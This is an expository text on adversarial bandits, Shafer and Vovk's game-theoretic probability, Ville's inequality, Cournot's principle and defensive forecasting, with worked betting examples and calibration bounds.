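So far the learner has seen the losses of all the experts, but often she sees only the result of her own action. In the foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi gives the example of a spam filter that gets user feedback only on the mail it lets through. When the learner sees only the loss of the action she chose, the problem is called a multi-armed bandit, after the gambler's slot machine, and the actions are called arms. A 2024 National Academy of Sciences memoir lists bandits and compound decision theory among Robbins's major innovations of 1951–1956. Statisticians usually assume that each arm has a fixed distribution of losses, but in the adversarial version nature may set the losses in any way.

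Exp3, by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire, runs exponential weights on estimates of the losses. The learner draws an arm according to her weights, divides the loss she sees by the probability of choosing that arm, and records 0 for all the others. If she plays an arm with probability 0.2 and sees a loss of 0.6, she records a loss of 3. Her expected record for that arm is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, the true loss. This holds for every arm, including those she rarely plays.

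The estimates are right on average but can be much larger than 1, so Hoeffding's lemma for losses between 0 and 1 no longer applies. The proof instead uses the inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for nonnegative x, which replaces the η²/8 term in each round with η²/2 times the weighted average of the squared estimates. An arm with probability p and loss ℓ contributes p × (ℓ/p)² to this average when the learner draws it. She draws it with probability p, so its expected contribution is ℓ², which is at most 1. With K arms, the expected value of the average is at most K, and the expected regret is at most (ln K)/η + ηTK/2. At the best η, this bound is √(2TK ln K).

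For 10 arms and 1,000 rounds the bound is 215, compared with 34 when the learner sees every arm's loss. For 100 arms it is 960, which is nearly vacuous over 1,000 rounds, while the full-information bound for 100 experts is 48. The calculation assumes that nature fixes its losses in advance. If later losses depend on the learner's earlier choices, playing one arm throughout would have led to different losses from those recorded, and policy regret accounts for this.

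The logarithm in the bound can be removed. Orabona describes an algorithm with regret of order √(TK), which replaces exponential weights with a rule based on Tsallis entropy, another measure of how evenly the weights are spread. No algorithm can avoid the factor √K, however. Suppose every arm's loss is a fair coin toss, except that one arm's chance of a loss is lower by a small amount ε. The learner must play an arm about 1/ε² times to tell whether it is the better one, so she needs about K/ε² plays to search all K arms. If ε is about √(K/T), the search takes about T rounds. In most rounds she therefore loses about ε more than the best arm would, which gives a total regret of order √(TK).

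## Game-theoretic probability: replacing the true distribution with a bet

A learner can have low regret against a panel of experts who all forecast badly, so a regret bound doesn't show whether any particular forecast was good. Statisticians usually judge a forecaster by asking whether the data could have come from the forecaster's distribution. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk instead test the forecaster by betting against the forecasts. A forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance should be willing to sell, for 0.30, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. If someone keeps trading such tickets and grows rich without borrowing, the forecasts were poor.

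### Probability as a price

The idea that a probability is a price dates from the beginning of the subject. *How to base probability theory on perfect-information games* (Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla, 2009) goes back to the letters Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat exchanged in 1654 about how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game. Peter and Paul are playing for 64 pistoles and have to stop when Peter needs one more point and Paul needs two. Fermat counted cases. Two more rounds could go four ways, and Paul wins in only one of them, so he should get 16. Pascal worked backwards. If Paul won the next round, the players would be level and his position would be worth 32. He has an even chance of reaching that position or getting nothing, so his current position is worth 16.

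Pascal's answer is also a betting plan. Someone who starts with 16 pistoles and can bet at even odds stakes all of it on Paul in the first round and, if Paul wins, all 32 in the second. He ends with 64 if Paul takes the prize and with nothing otherwise. Paul's probability is 1/4 because the plan costs 16 pistoles, a quarter of the prize.

Fermat's method grew into measure theory, the standard foundation since Andrei Kolmogorov's book of 1933. Pascal's returned through Jean Ville, whose 1939 book criticized Richard von Mises's definition of randomness. Von Mises had called a sequence of 0s and 1s random if a gambler who chooses which terms to bet on as the sequence unfolds can never pick out a subsequence with a different frequency of 1s. Ville showed that a gambler can still get rich betting on a sequence that passes this test, by varying the size and direction of his bets. Ville therefore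 considered all betting strategies that never risk debt, which he called martingales, and required that none of them make the gambler infinitely rich. He soon used the word for the gambler's capital as well. Joseph Doob later dropped the gambler and kept the capital as a sequence of random variables, which is the martingale that textbooks now teach.

Shafer and Vovk revived the gambling approach to probability in 2001 with *Probability and Finance: It's Only a Game!* and published a second book, *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance*, in 2019. The Game-Theoretic Probability and Finance Project has posted more than 50 working papers since the first book.

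### The protocol

The simplest version of their game concerns events that either happen or don't. Sceptic starts with capital K₀ = 1. In round n:

1. Forecaster announces a price pₙ between 0 and 1 for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.
2. Sceptic buys sₙ tickets. The number may be a fraction, and a negative number means that he sells.
3. Reality, as Shafer and Vovk call nature, chooses the outcome yₙ, which is 1 or 0.
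4. Sceptic's capital becomes Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + sₙ(yₙ − pₙ).

All three see every move as it is made. Sceptic must bet so that his capital cannot fall below zero, whatever the others do. Without this rule he could double his stake after every loss until he finished ahead, and getting rich would not be evidence against the forecasts.

Forecaster needs no probability distribution. Shafer and Vovk (2001) use weather forecasting to explain why this matters. In measure-theoretic probability, tonight's forecast is a conditional probability from a distribution over all possible weather, fixed at the outset. That distribution would also have to contain tonight's forecast after every sequence of weather that could have occurred but didn't. Real forecasters have no such distribution, since they learn as they go and keep receiving new maps. In the game, only the announced prices and the actual outcomes matter,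 a restriction that Philip Dawid had proposed in the 1980s as the prequential principle. The theorems concern what Sceptic can achieve whether Reality is random, adversarial or colluding with Forecaster.

### Sixty heads in a hundred

Suppose Forecaster prices heads at 0.5 for each of 100 tosses. Sceptic suspects that the coin favours heads, and before every toss he stakes 20% of his current capital on heads at even odds. A head multiplies his capital by 1.2 and a tail by 0.8, in whatever order they come. After 60 heads and 40 tails he has 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5, times his starting capital.

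The figure of 20% comes from the Kelly criterion, which maximizes the expected logarithm of a bettor's capital under his own estimate of the probabilities. *Bayesian logistic betting strategy against probability forecasting* (2012) sets Sceptic's stakes this way. For someone who thinks heads has a 60% chance, the best stake at even odds is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20% of his capital. Each head then multiplies his capital by 0.6/0.5 and each tail by 0.4/0.5, so his final capital is the probability of the whole sequence under a 60% coin divided by its probability under a fair coin.

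*What is risk?* (Shafer, 2008) reproduces Ville's strategy for a gambler with no particular bias in mind. The gambler subtracts the number of tails from the number of heads so far, divides by the number of tosses so far plus two, and stakes that fraction of his capital on heads (or on tails, if the fraction is negative). After n tosses with r heads, his capital is 2ⁿ r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)!. A third gambler might put everything on one event, "60 heads or more", which has probability 0.028 if the coin is fair and so pays about 35 to 1. He can build this bet from bets on single tosses, as Pascal built his.

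| Heads in 100 tosses | 20% on heads each time | Ville's strategy | All on "60 or more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 55 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 60 | 7.5 | 0.91 | 35 |
| 65 | 57 | 11 | 35 |
| 70 | 432 | 427 | 35 |

Ville's gambler wins less because he doesn't know the bias, and after 60 heads in 100 tosses he still has slightly less than he started with. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, he would have about 20 million times his starting stake. The third gambler does best at exactly 60 heads but has nothing at 59.

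Ville's inequality shows how strongly a capital of 7.5 counts against Forecaster. If the outcomes follow a probability distribution, and Forecaster's prices are its conditional probabilities, then the probability that Sceptic's capital ever reaches C is at most 1/C. To prove this, suppose that Sceptic stops betting as soon as he has at least C. Every ticket costs its expected payoff, so his expected capital remains 1 in every round. His capital is never negative, so its expected value is at least C times the probability that he has reached C. That probability is therefore at most 1/C, however many rounds they play. If the coin were fair, the 20% bettor would reach 7.5 with probability at most 1/7.5, or about 0.13, so reaching it is mild evidence of bias.

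Ville also proved a converse. For any event whose probability under the distribution is ε or less, some strategy multiplies Sceptic's capital by at least 1/ε whenever the event happens. So every classical test that rejects a distribution when an improbable event occurs has a matching betting strategy.

Betting also gives Sceptic a freedom that the classical test lacks. In the 1930s Joseph Rhine's laboratory, which was looking for extrasensory perception, stopped testing each subject once the success rate looked significant and then pooled the results, and statisticians had to work out how to correct for it. A bettor who has 7.5 after 100 tosses may simply decide to go on, staking the 7.5. If the next hundred tosses bring another 60 heads, he has 56. Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, allows this on three conditions:

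- Sceptic may not bring in fresh money.
- If he has run several tests against the same forecaster, he must report the total final capital over the total initial capital, and not only his successes.
- He must report what he has at the end. If he reached 7.5 and then gambled it down to 2, his score is 2.

Ville's inequality bounds the chance that his capital ever reaches 7.5, so a peak he has since lost still has some value as evidence. But he can no longer stake the lost money on the next experiment.

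### A strategy that grows rich if the law of large numbers fails

The usual law of large numbers states that the frequency of heads in independent tosses of a fair coin converges to one half with probability one. The game-theoretic version requires neither independence nor a fixed probability. Let Aₙ be the average of yᵢ − pᵢ over the first n rounds, which is the frequency of the event minus its average price. Sceptic has a strategy that never puts him in debt and makes him infinitely rich unless Aₙ converges to 0. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018) proves this by writing the strategy down.

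Choose a number ε between 0 and ½. In each round Sceptic buys ε tickets for every unit of capital he holds, so his capital after n rounds is the product of the factors 1 + ε(yᵢ − pᵢ). No factor is below ½, so he is never in debt. For any t between −½ and ½, ln(1 + t) is at least t − t². Each difference yᵢ − pᵢ lies between −1 and 1, so its square is at most 1. Taking logarithms and adding up gives

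ln Kₙ ≥ εn(Aₙ − ε).

Sceptic therefore has at least e^(ε²n) whenever Aₙ is at least 2ε. Suppose Forecaster keeps saying 50% while the event happens 60% of the time. With ε = 0.05, Sceptic has at least e²⁵, or 72 billion, after 10,000 rounds.

This catches events that happen too often. To catch those that happen too rarely, Sceptic runs a second account that sells ε tickets per unit of capital. To catch deviations of every size, he splits his starting capital among infinitely many accounts, putting half into a pair with ε = ½, a quarter into a pair with ε = ¼, and so on. If Aₙ does not converge to 0, then |Aₙ| is at least some fixed δ > 0 infinitely often. An account with ε < δ/2 then grows without bound, and so does the total, because no account is ever negative.

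Sceptic's capital might exceed every bound and still fall back in between, so he saves part of his winnings. Each time his working capital doubles from 1 to 2, he permanently sets 1 aside and continues betting with the other 1. His savings never decrease, and his total capital tends to infinity.

The argument does not depend on how Reality chooses. Reality can make the frequencies stray, but only by letting Sceptic get rich. Other strategies force Reality into the same choice with a single account. *On a simple strategy weakly forcing the strong law of large numbers in the bounded forecasting game* analyses a Sceptic whose stake is proportional to the average deviation so far, so he bets more when the bias has been larger. The paper concedes that this motive is shaky, since Reality moves after seeing the bet and need not continue the bias, but the theorem still holds.

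### Upper probability

Sceptic cannot become infinitely rich in a finite game, so the finite theory is based on how much starting capital he needs to guarantee a given payoff. The upper probability of an event is the least starting capital with which he can, without ever going into debt, guarantee having at least 1 at the end if the event happens. Its lower probability is one minus the upper probability that it does not happen.

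Shafer gives at most 1/(4Nε²) as the upper probability that, after N rounds, the frequency differs from the average price by ε or more. The following strategy achieves this bound. Let S be the sum of the differences yᵢ − pᵢ before the current round. Sceptic starts with 1/(4Nε²) and buys (2S + 1 − 2p)/(N²ε²) tickets at price p. In a round where the difference is x = y − p, S² grows by 2Sx + x². Since y is either 0 or 1, x² equals p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)x, which is at most ¼ + (1 − 2p)x. Sceptic's gain, multiplied by N²ε², therefore falls short of the growth in S² by at most ¼ per round, and his starting capital covers this shortfall for all N rounds. He ends with at least S²/(N²ε²), which is 1 or more whenever the event has happened. For 1,000 rounds and ε = 0.1 he needs to start with only 0.025, so he multiplies his money by at least 40 if the deviation occurs.

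In the same game, rain on the first day has upper probability 1 and lower probability 0, because Forecaster may announce any price. Although nobody can say in advance how likely rain is, large gaps between forecasts and frequencies would cost Forecaster a lot of money. When Forecaster must follow a known probability distribution, the upper and lower probabilities both equal the ordinary probability in the standard cases.

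### Testing a partial claim

A forecaster may want to commit only to a bound on a probability. Suppose he claims that each day is dry with probability at least 0.7. Rain then has probability at most 0.3, so he should be content to sell rain tickets at 0.3, but his claim doesn't commit him to buying them at any price. Sceptic may therefore buy rain tickets but not sell them.

Suppose Sceptic thinks the probability of rain is 1/2. Under the Kelly criterion, he spends 2/7 of his capital on rain tickets every day. On a rainy day the tickets return 10/3 of the stake, and his capital grows by a factor of 5/3. On a dry day he loses the stake and keeps 5/7 of his capital. If it rains on 50 days out of 100, he will have multiplied his capital by (5/3 × 5/7)⁵⁰, or about 6,100.

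Ville's inequality still applies, in a stronger form. If the chance of rain on a given morning is at most 0.3, a ticket costs at least its expected payoff, so Sceptic's expected capital cannot rise. The probability that Sceptic's capital ever reaches 6,100 is therefore at most 1/6,100 under every distribution the claim allows, including those in which nature picks a new chance of rain each morning based on all past weather and Sceptic's bets. One strategy thus tests infinitely many distributions at once, without a search for the most favourable one.

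The test works in only one direction. After 100 dry days Sceptic would have almost nothing, as he should, because endless dry weather is compatible with the claim. A forecaster who said that the chance was exactly 0.7 would also have to sell dry tickets at that price. If Sceptic had staked everything on dry weather each day, he would have multiplied his capital by (10/7)¹⁰⁰, about 3 × 10¹⁵.

### How a menu of bets expresses a credal set

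In each round, Forecaster in effect claims that the bets on offer are not profitable, which rules out every distribution under which the bettor would expect to gain. Frongillo (2025), in *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability*, calls the remaining distributions "consistent" with the bets. For a rain ticket priced at 0.3, these are the distributions in which rain has probability 0.3 or less. Each bet imposes a linear inequality on the probabilities, so the consistent distributions form a closed convex set. If this set is nonempty, it is a credal set. If it is empty and there are finitely many outcomes and bets, Sceptic can combine the bets into a sure win, and Forecaster has been incoherent.

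Conversely, Forecaster can express any credal set by pricing each payoff at its largest expected value over the set. For the forecast that rain has a chance between 0.2 and 0.6, two tickets suffice, one on rain at 0.6 and one on dry weather at 0.8. The lower expectation of a payoff is the highest price at which Sceptic can sell it. For example, leaving the umbrella at home pays 1 if the day is dry, and its lower expectation is 0.4. Sceptic can sell that payoff for 0.4 because doing so is the same bet as buying a rain ticket at 0.6.

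Shafer and Vovk use a share to show how a price can be left undetermined when too few bets are available. The share costs $8 today, and an option will pay $100 if it rises tomorrow. If the share can only go to $5 or $10, the option is worth exactly $60, because someone with $60 can borrow $100, buy 20 shares, and have either $100 or nothing after repaying the loan. If the share can also stay at $8, no quantity of shares reproduces the option. Its upper price is still $60, but its lower price is zero. Across the distributions that make trading the share a fair bet, the probability of a rise ranges from 0 to 0.6.

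Over many rounds, such a menu lets nature vary the chance of rain within a range, as infra-Bayesian theory also does. If the chance moves from 0.2 to 0.6 partway through, Sceptic still can't expect to profit at the prices for that range. No menu of daily bets can express the stronger claim that the chance is the same every day, at some unknown value in that range. Frongillo points out that a set of distributions that comes from bets must allow a switch from one member to another mid-sequence.

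### Cournot's principle

It is mathematically possible for a fair coin to give 60 heads, or for a climate that is really 70% dry to have 50 wet days. Ville's inequality shows only that Sceptic's success is improbable if the forecasts are right. To conclude that the forecasts were bad, one needs a further, non-mathematical rule, usually called Cournot's principle after Antoine Augustin Cournot. It states that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen.

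*From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (Shafer, 2006) traces the history of the principle. Jacob Bernoulli treated very high probability as "moral certainty" in 1713. Cournot went further in 1843, arguing that a heavy cone could in theory balance on its tip but that this is physically impossible, and that probability theory acquires content only by ruling out such events. Paul Lévy and others held that probability connects to the world only through this principle, and Kolmogorov included a version of it in his book. It then faded from the textbooks. Doob thought that applications could be left to practitioners, and the philosophers who came to dominate the subject in English had other concerns.

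The law of large numbers does not connect probability to frequency on its own, so it cannot replace Cournot's principle. *Generalization of the Born rule* (2008), a paper on quantum mechanics, explains why. A limit theorem does not specify how many tosses are enough. An inequality with a bound like 1/(4Nε²) does, but it shows only that a large deviation has a small probability, and somebody still has to decide that it won't happen. According to *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024), the principle has another use in Kolmogorov's framework. The probability measure and the experiment are separate there, and the principle is the criterion for deciding whether they belong together.

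One old objection is that something improbable always happens, since any particular sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and yet one of them must occur. This is why the event has to be named beforehand, and Shafer observes that betting ensures this, since nobody can bet on a toss after seeing it. The German philosopher Johannes von Kries made a subtler objection in 1886. He thought Bernoulli's theorem shows only that a large deviation is as unlikely as some other unlikely event, such as a long run of successes, and doesn't establish what will happen. Shafer calls the dispute a quibble about words, because both sides behave as if the event will not happen. Bruno de Finetti, who saw probabilities as personal betting rates, regarded the principle as a tautology, because to call an event very improbable is already to act as if it will not occur.

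The choice of threshold is harder to dismiss. As *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) notes, anyone who applies the principle must decide how small a probability to neglect. The mathematician Émile Borel proposed one in a million on the human scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the cosmic one. By Borel's human standard, the rain bettor, with capital of 6,100, has not refuted the forecaster. By the one-in-twenty convention common in statistics, he has done so easily, but the coin bettor, with 7.5, has not. Betting makes the problem less serious, because capital measures discredit by degree and can be reported without first choosing a threshold.

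In the game, the principle is that a strategy that never risks debt will not multiply Sceptic's capital by a large factor. This version needs only prices, not a distribution, so it can cover a claim such as "dry with probability at least 0.7", which does not give an exact probability for most events.

### What an unbeaten forecaster has shown

If Sceptic gets rich, he has evidence against the prices, but much less follows if he doesn't, because another strategy might have made money on the same outcomes. Suppose the coin alternates between heads and tails for 100 tosses, starting with heads, and each bettor starts with 1 and bets at a price of 0.5. The 20% bettor finishes with 0.13, Ville's strategy with 0.12, and the gambler on "60 or more" with nothing. A fourth bettor, who from the second toss onward stakes everything on the opposite of the last toss, finishes with 2⁹⁹.

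Sceptic can guard against this by averaging strategies. If he divides his capital equally among a thousand of them and one multiplies its share by a million, he still ends with at least a thousand times what he began with. But he has to think of the successful strategy beforehand, and he can't test everything, because his capital is finite and each strategy he adds leaves less for the others.

The bettor's information also matters. If it rains on half of all days and a forecaster says 50% every evening, a bettor who knows nothing more will not get rich, but one with a weather map soon will. Whether prices go unbeaten therefore depends on the prices, the bets on offer and what the bettor knows. Shafer argues that if no speculator can beat the prices in a financial market, it does not follow that they are right, since prices that differ from them by a factor of two or ten might be equally hard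 to beat. A forecaster can even choose forecasts that pass a given test whatever happens, without any insight into the weather.

After a long run of serious betting, we can conclude only that nobody has found a profitable flaw in the prices with the strategies and information tried so far. Relying on the prices tomorrow means assuming that this will continue, which no theorem about the game can establish. This assumption is called Cournot's principle.

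Whether anyone makes it depends on who sets the prices. Shafer and Vovk distinguish three cases.

| Source of the prices | Is Cournot's principle assumed? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A theory or observed regularities | Yes | Quantum mechanics |
| A person's own choices among risks | No | De Finetti's subjective probability |
| A market | Optional | Opening prices of a share |

The theorems hold in all three cases, but Sceptic's getting rich is evidence only against a claim that he would not. If the prices come from a physical theory, his gains are evidence against the theory. If they are the odds at which one person is willing to bet, that person has lost money, but offering the odds did not commit them to predicting that Sceptic would fail. An investor can use share prices to hedge a debt without any opinion on whether a trader could beat the market.

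Shafer and Vovk also recommend that a forecaster who has been refuted withdraw some of his offers, whereas statisticians tend to replace a failed model with a more elaborate one. After the 50 wet days, he might retreat from "dry with probability at least 0.7" to "at least 0.4", and sell rain tickets at 0.6. This is honest, but he can withdraw too much. If he sells rain tickets only at a price of 1, he can never lose a bet, but his credal set contains every distribution, so his forecast doesn't help a walker decide whether to take an umbrella.

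## Defensive forecasting: predictions that pass tests whatever happens

If Sceptic's capital measures how badly the forecasts have failed, Forecaster should choose forecasts that keep it low. He can often do this without knowing anything about the events he is forecasting. Statisticians discovered this while studying calibration, the requirement that, for example, events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time.

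### A Bayesian is certain of her own calibration

In 1982 Philip Dawid proved that a Bayesian must expect to be calibrated. Suppose she has a probability distribution P over infinite sequences of weather, and each morning she announces the conditional probability of rain under P. Then P assigns probability 1 to her forecasts being calibrated in the long run.

This follows from the betting strategies for the law of large numbers. Sceptic can bet only on the days when she says about 30%, using the strategy that makes him infinitely rich unless the average gap between outcomes and forecasts shrinks to zero. By Ville's inequality, the probability under P that he gets infinitely rich is 0.

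The theorem is about her beliefs, not the actual weather. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) points out that she may learn something about the sequence from a record of miscalibration, but it can never give her a reason to change her method, because she is certain of her prior. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), however, Dawid argues that such a record discredits her whole distribution, because an event she was certain of did not occur.

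### Nature can defeat any deterministic forecaster

In a comment on David Oakes's 1985 paper *Self-calibrating priors do not exist*, Dawid gave a simple construction by which Nature can defeat any forecaster who follows a fixed rule, much as it defeats a deterministic predictor of bits. Nature makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. The forecaster's score groups the days by forecast and adds up the gaps between the actual and expected number of wet days in each group. After T days the total is at least T/2, whatever rule the forecaster follows.

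This doesn't contradict the 1982 theorem, because a Bayesian forecaster's distribution P gives the whole sequence probability zero. Each day nature picks an outcome to which she gave a probability of at most one half, so P gives the first n days a probability of at most (1/2)ⁿ.

### Foster and Vohra's randomized forecaster

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra avoided this problem in 1998 with a forecaster that draws each forecast at random. Nature must choose the outcome before the draw, as it must against a learner who randomizes. For every sequence of outcomes, the forecasts are then calibrated in the long run with probability 1, where the probability comes only from the forecaster's own randomization.

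Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, outline a short proof by Sergiu Hart that uses von Neumann's minimax theorem. Take 1,000 rounds and let the forecaster use only the eleven forecasts 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. Suppose at first that in every round he knows the probability that nature will produce a 1. He announces the nearest of the eleven values, and the rounding adds at most 0.05 per round to his calibration error, or 50 in all. Random variation also adds to the error. If he uses a forecast n times, the number of 1s differs from its expected value by at most about √n/2 on average, and over eleven forecasts these differences add up to at most √(11 × 1,000)/2, or about 52. His expected error is therefore at most about 102.

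We can treat the 1,000 rounds as a single game in which nature tries to make the error large. Whatever mixed strategy nature announced in advance, the forecaster could calculate the chances and keep the expected error to at most 102. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster therefore has a mixed strategy that guarantees this bound without the announcement. With about T^(1/3) possible forecasts, the same argument gives an error of order T^(2/3) over T rounds. This proves that the strategy exists but gives no efficient way to compute it. Foster constructed such a strategy in 1999 from Blackwell's approachability theorem.

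### The price at which Sceptic has no reason to trade

Vovk and colleagues removed the randomization by changing the test. In their version of the betting game, Sceptic starts each round by stating how many tickets he would buy at every possible price. His order at price p is S(p), which is negative if he would sell. Forecaster then announces p, Reality picks the outcome y, and Sceptic gains S(p)(y − p).

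If S is continuous, so that a tiny change in the price never makes the order jump, then Forecaster can always prevent Sceptic from gaining.

1. If S(p) is zero at some price, Forecaster announces that price, and no trade takes place.
2. If Sceptic would buy at every price, Forecaster announces 1. Sceptic pays 1 for tickets that return at most 1.
3. If Sceptic would sell at every price, Forecaster announces 0. Sceptic hands over for nothing tickets that may pay 1.

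A continuous function that is never zero cannot change sign, so these cases cover every possibility. Sceptic's capital never rises, even if Reality sees the forecast before choosing the outcome. For example, if the order is S(p) = 3 − 5p, Sceptic would buy three tickets at a price of 0 and sell two at a price of 1, so Forecaster announces 0.6, the price at which Sceptic doesn't want to trade. Forecaster finds this price without estimating anything about the next event.

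Forecaster needs to know only Sceptic's order for the current round, not his later plans. In *Predictions as statements and decisions* (2006), Vovk traces the idea to a lemma by Levin, which gives ideal forecasts for any test of randomness. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* (2005) extends the theorem to vector outcomes, replacing the three cases with a fixed-point argument. The market estimator in Appel and Kosoy's infra-Bayesian theory also relies on prices that leave bettors little to gain.

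A forecaster who wants to pass many tests at once can combine them into one. Shafer (2007), in *Game-Theoretic Probability and Defensive Forecasting*, proposes averaging the betting strategies that profit from the most important ways forecasts can fail. If the average is continuous, Forecaster defeats it by the argument above, so none of the strategies can make Sceptic very rich. Shafer considers continuity a reasonable requirement because betting strategies that test for calibration can be continuous.

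### Repeating the last bit

The quality of the forecasts depends on what Sceptic tests. If he tests only whether events happen more often than forecast, he buys at every price, and Forecaster passes the test by forecasting 100% every day.

Perdomo and Recht work through the two-sided version for a sequence of bits, where Forecaster tries to keep his average forecast close to the average outcome. He forecasts 0 in the first round. In each later round he adds up the past outcomes minus the past forecasts, and forecasts 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. After the first round the sum equals the first bit, so the second forecast is the first bit. The sum after two rounds then equals the second bit. The same happens in every later round, so from the second round on he repeats the previous bit.

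The sum of the forecasts therefore equals the sum of all the bits except the last, so the average forecast and the average outcome differ by at most 1/T. No method can do much better, since nature chooses the last bit after seeing the last forecast. But on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, Forecaster is certain and wrong in every round after the first. Over 100 rounds that makes 99 errors, yet the forecasts average 0.49 and the outcomes 0.50.

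Perdomo and Recht describe a forecaster who must announce an upper limit for each day's temperature, and the temperature should stay below the limit on 90% of days. He can achieve this without any temperature data by announcing an impossibly high limit on nine days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the tenth.

Testing for calibration at each level of forecast rules out such tricks. Sceptic runs many small accounts, each of which bets only when the forecast is close to a particular value, with a stake that shrinks smoothly to zero as the forecast moves away. Vovk and colleagues derive a simple algorithm, K29, from this mixture. It weights each past error by how close that round's forecast was to the candidate forecast p, and chooses the p at which the weighted errors add up to zero.

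On 1,000 random fair bits, K29's forecasts were almost identical to those of Laplace's rule, which forecasts roughly the past frequency of 1s. The sequence then continued with 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. They rose again when the ones began, but lingered for a while around 0.5.

### What continuity replaces

K29 is deterministic, so Dawid's construction still applies to it. Sceptic could profit from the construction by buying one ticket when the forecast is below 0.5 and selling one when it is 0.5 or above. On Dawid's sequence, this strategy gains at least 0.5 in every round. But his order jumps from +1 to −1 without passing through zero, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

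Against this sequence, the forecasts of a defensive forecaster with sufficiently fine tests converge to 0.5. They are slightly below 0.5 when the outcome is 1, and at or slightly above it when the outcome is 0. Someone who separates forecasts of 0.4999 from forecasts of 0.5001 will find them completely miscalibrated, since every event in the first group happened and none in the second did. As Vovk and colleagues point out, an observer who can measure forecasts only to a finite precision can't detect this. She groups these days together and finds that about half of the events forecast at 50% happened.

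Forecaster can handle the jump by randomizing, for example by tossing a fair coin to choose between 0.499 and 0.5. The jumping Sceptic buys a ticket at the first price and sells one at the second, so his expected gain is ½(y − 0.499) − ½(y − 0.5), or 0.0005, whether y is 0 or 1. Nature must commit to y before the toss, as in Foster and Vohra's game. If she saw the forecast first, Sceptic would again gain at least half a unit a round.

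*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) shows that the randomized method follows from the continuous one if Forecaster first smooths Sceptic's orders so that they vary continuously with the forecast. A forecaster can also run the deterministic algorithm in private and randomize only what he announces. If the algorithm gives 0.89 and he announces multiples of 0.05, he announces 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2. With about T^(1/3) possible announcements, this keeps the error at each to order T^(2/3).

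### The general algorithm and outcome indistinguishability

Perdomo and Recht present defensive forecasting as a single recipe. The forecaster first chooses features, which are numbers computed from the forecast p and any information x available beforehand. In every round he multiplies the features by the error y − p and adds the result to a running total E, a vector with one entry per feature. Before the next round he computes S(p), the dot product of the new features with E, for each candidate p. If S(1) is at least 0 he forecasts 1, and if S(0) is at most 0 he forecasts 0. Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and he finds a point where it is zero by repeatedly halving the interval.

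In each round the squared length of E changes by 2(y − p)S(p) plus (y − p)² times the squared length of the features. The choice of p ensures that the first term is never positive. If the features have length at most M, then E has length at most M√T after T rounds. The same kind of calculation bounds the regret of Blackwell's strategy.

With a constant feature of 1, the recipe repeats the previous bit (if ties go to 0). Suppose the forecaster adds p itself as a second feature and faces 0, 1, 0, 1, … again. If he starts at 0.5, his next six forecasts are 0, 1, 0, 0.4, 0.07 and 0.77, and by round 100 they alternate between about 0.43 and 0.55. He is no longer confidently wrong, but he still hasn't learned the pattern. If he also adds the previous bit as a feature, his total squared error will exceed that of the best linear rule by at most order √T. The linear rule "one minus the previous bit"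 makes no errors on this sequence, so his average error goes to zero.

Low values of E imply what Perdomo and Recht call outcome indistinguishability, a term Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021. An examiner chooses a statistic f(x, p, y), such as the squared error of the forecast, and computes its average on the actual outcomes. She also computes the average she would expect if each outcome had been the toss of a coin whose bias was that round's forecast. For the statistics covered by the features, the two averages differ by at most order 1/√T.

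The proof uses the fact that y is either 0 or 1, so f equals its value at y = 0 plus y times d, where d is the change in f when y goes from 0 to 1. In each round, the actual value of f therefore differs from its expected value by d(y − p). If d is a fixed weighted sum of the features, these differences add up to the same weighted sum of the entries of E, which the algorithm keeps small. For squared error, d is 1 − 2p, so the features 1 and p are enough.

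No coins were actually tossed, and nature may have picked the bits with full knowledge of the forecasts. The examiner can also catch the forecaster with a statistic he didn't prepare for. For example, in the alternating sequence every bit after the first differs from the one before it, while coins with a bias near one half would produce a change only about 50% of the time.

The forecaster achieves low regret by acting as if his forecasts were true, taking in every round the action with the smallest expected loss under p. His total loss is then close to its expectation under the fictional coins, and so is the total loss of each fixed action. No fixed action has a smaller expected loss than his, so none can have a much smaller total loss. Perdomo and Recht obtain a regret of at most 2B√(2T), where B is the largest difference that the outcome can make to the loss of any action. For squared error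 over 1,000 rounds this bound is 89, while guessing the running average guarantees a regret of at most 32.

The argument works only if the outcome's effect on the loss of the chosen action varies continuously with the forecast. For the walker, this effect jumps at a 50% chance of rain, where she switches from leaving her umbrella to carrying it, so she still has to randomize. The advantage of the method is that a forecaster can list several sets of features together, and so be calibrated and have low regret with the same forecasts.

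### How small the calibration error can be

Researchers have settled the best rate for smooth calibration error but not for the classical calibration error used above, which treats every distinct forecast as a separate group. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) shows that tiny changes in the forecasts can greatly change the classical error. If half of the outcomes are 1s and the forecast is always 0.5, the error is zero. If the forecaster shifts each forecast by a different tiny amount, every round becomes its own group and the error jumps to about T/2. Smooth calibration error is the largest total the differences y − p can reach when each is multiplied by a weight that lies between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than the forecast does.

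| Measure | Best known guarantee | Proven lower limit | The two for a million rounds, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical error | T^0.66294 | T^0.54389 | 9,500 and 1,830 |
| Smooth error | √T | √T | 1,000 and 1,000 |

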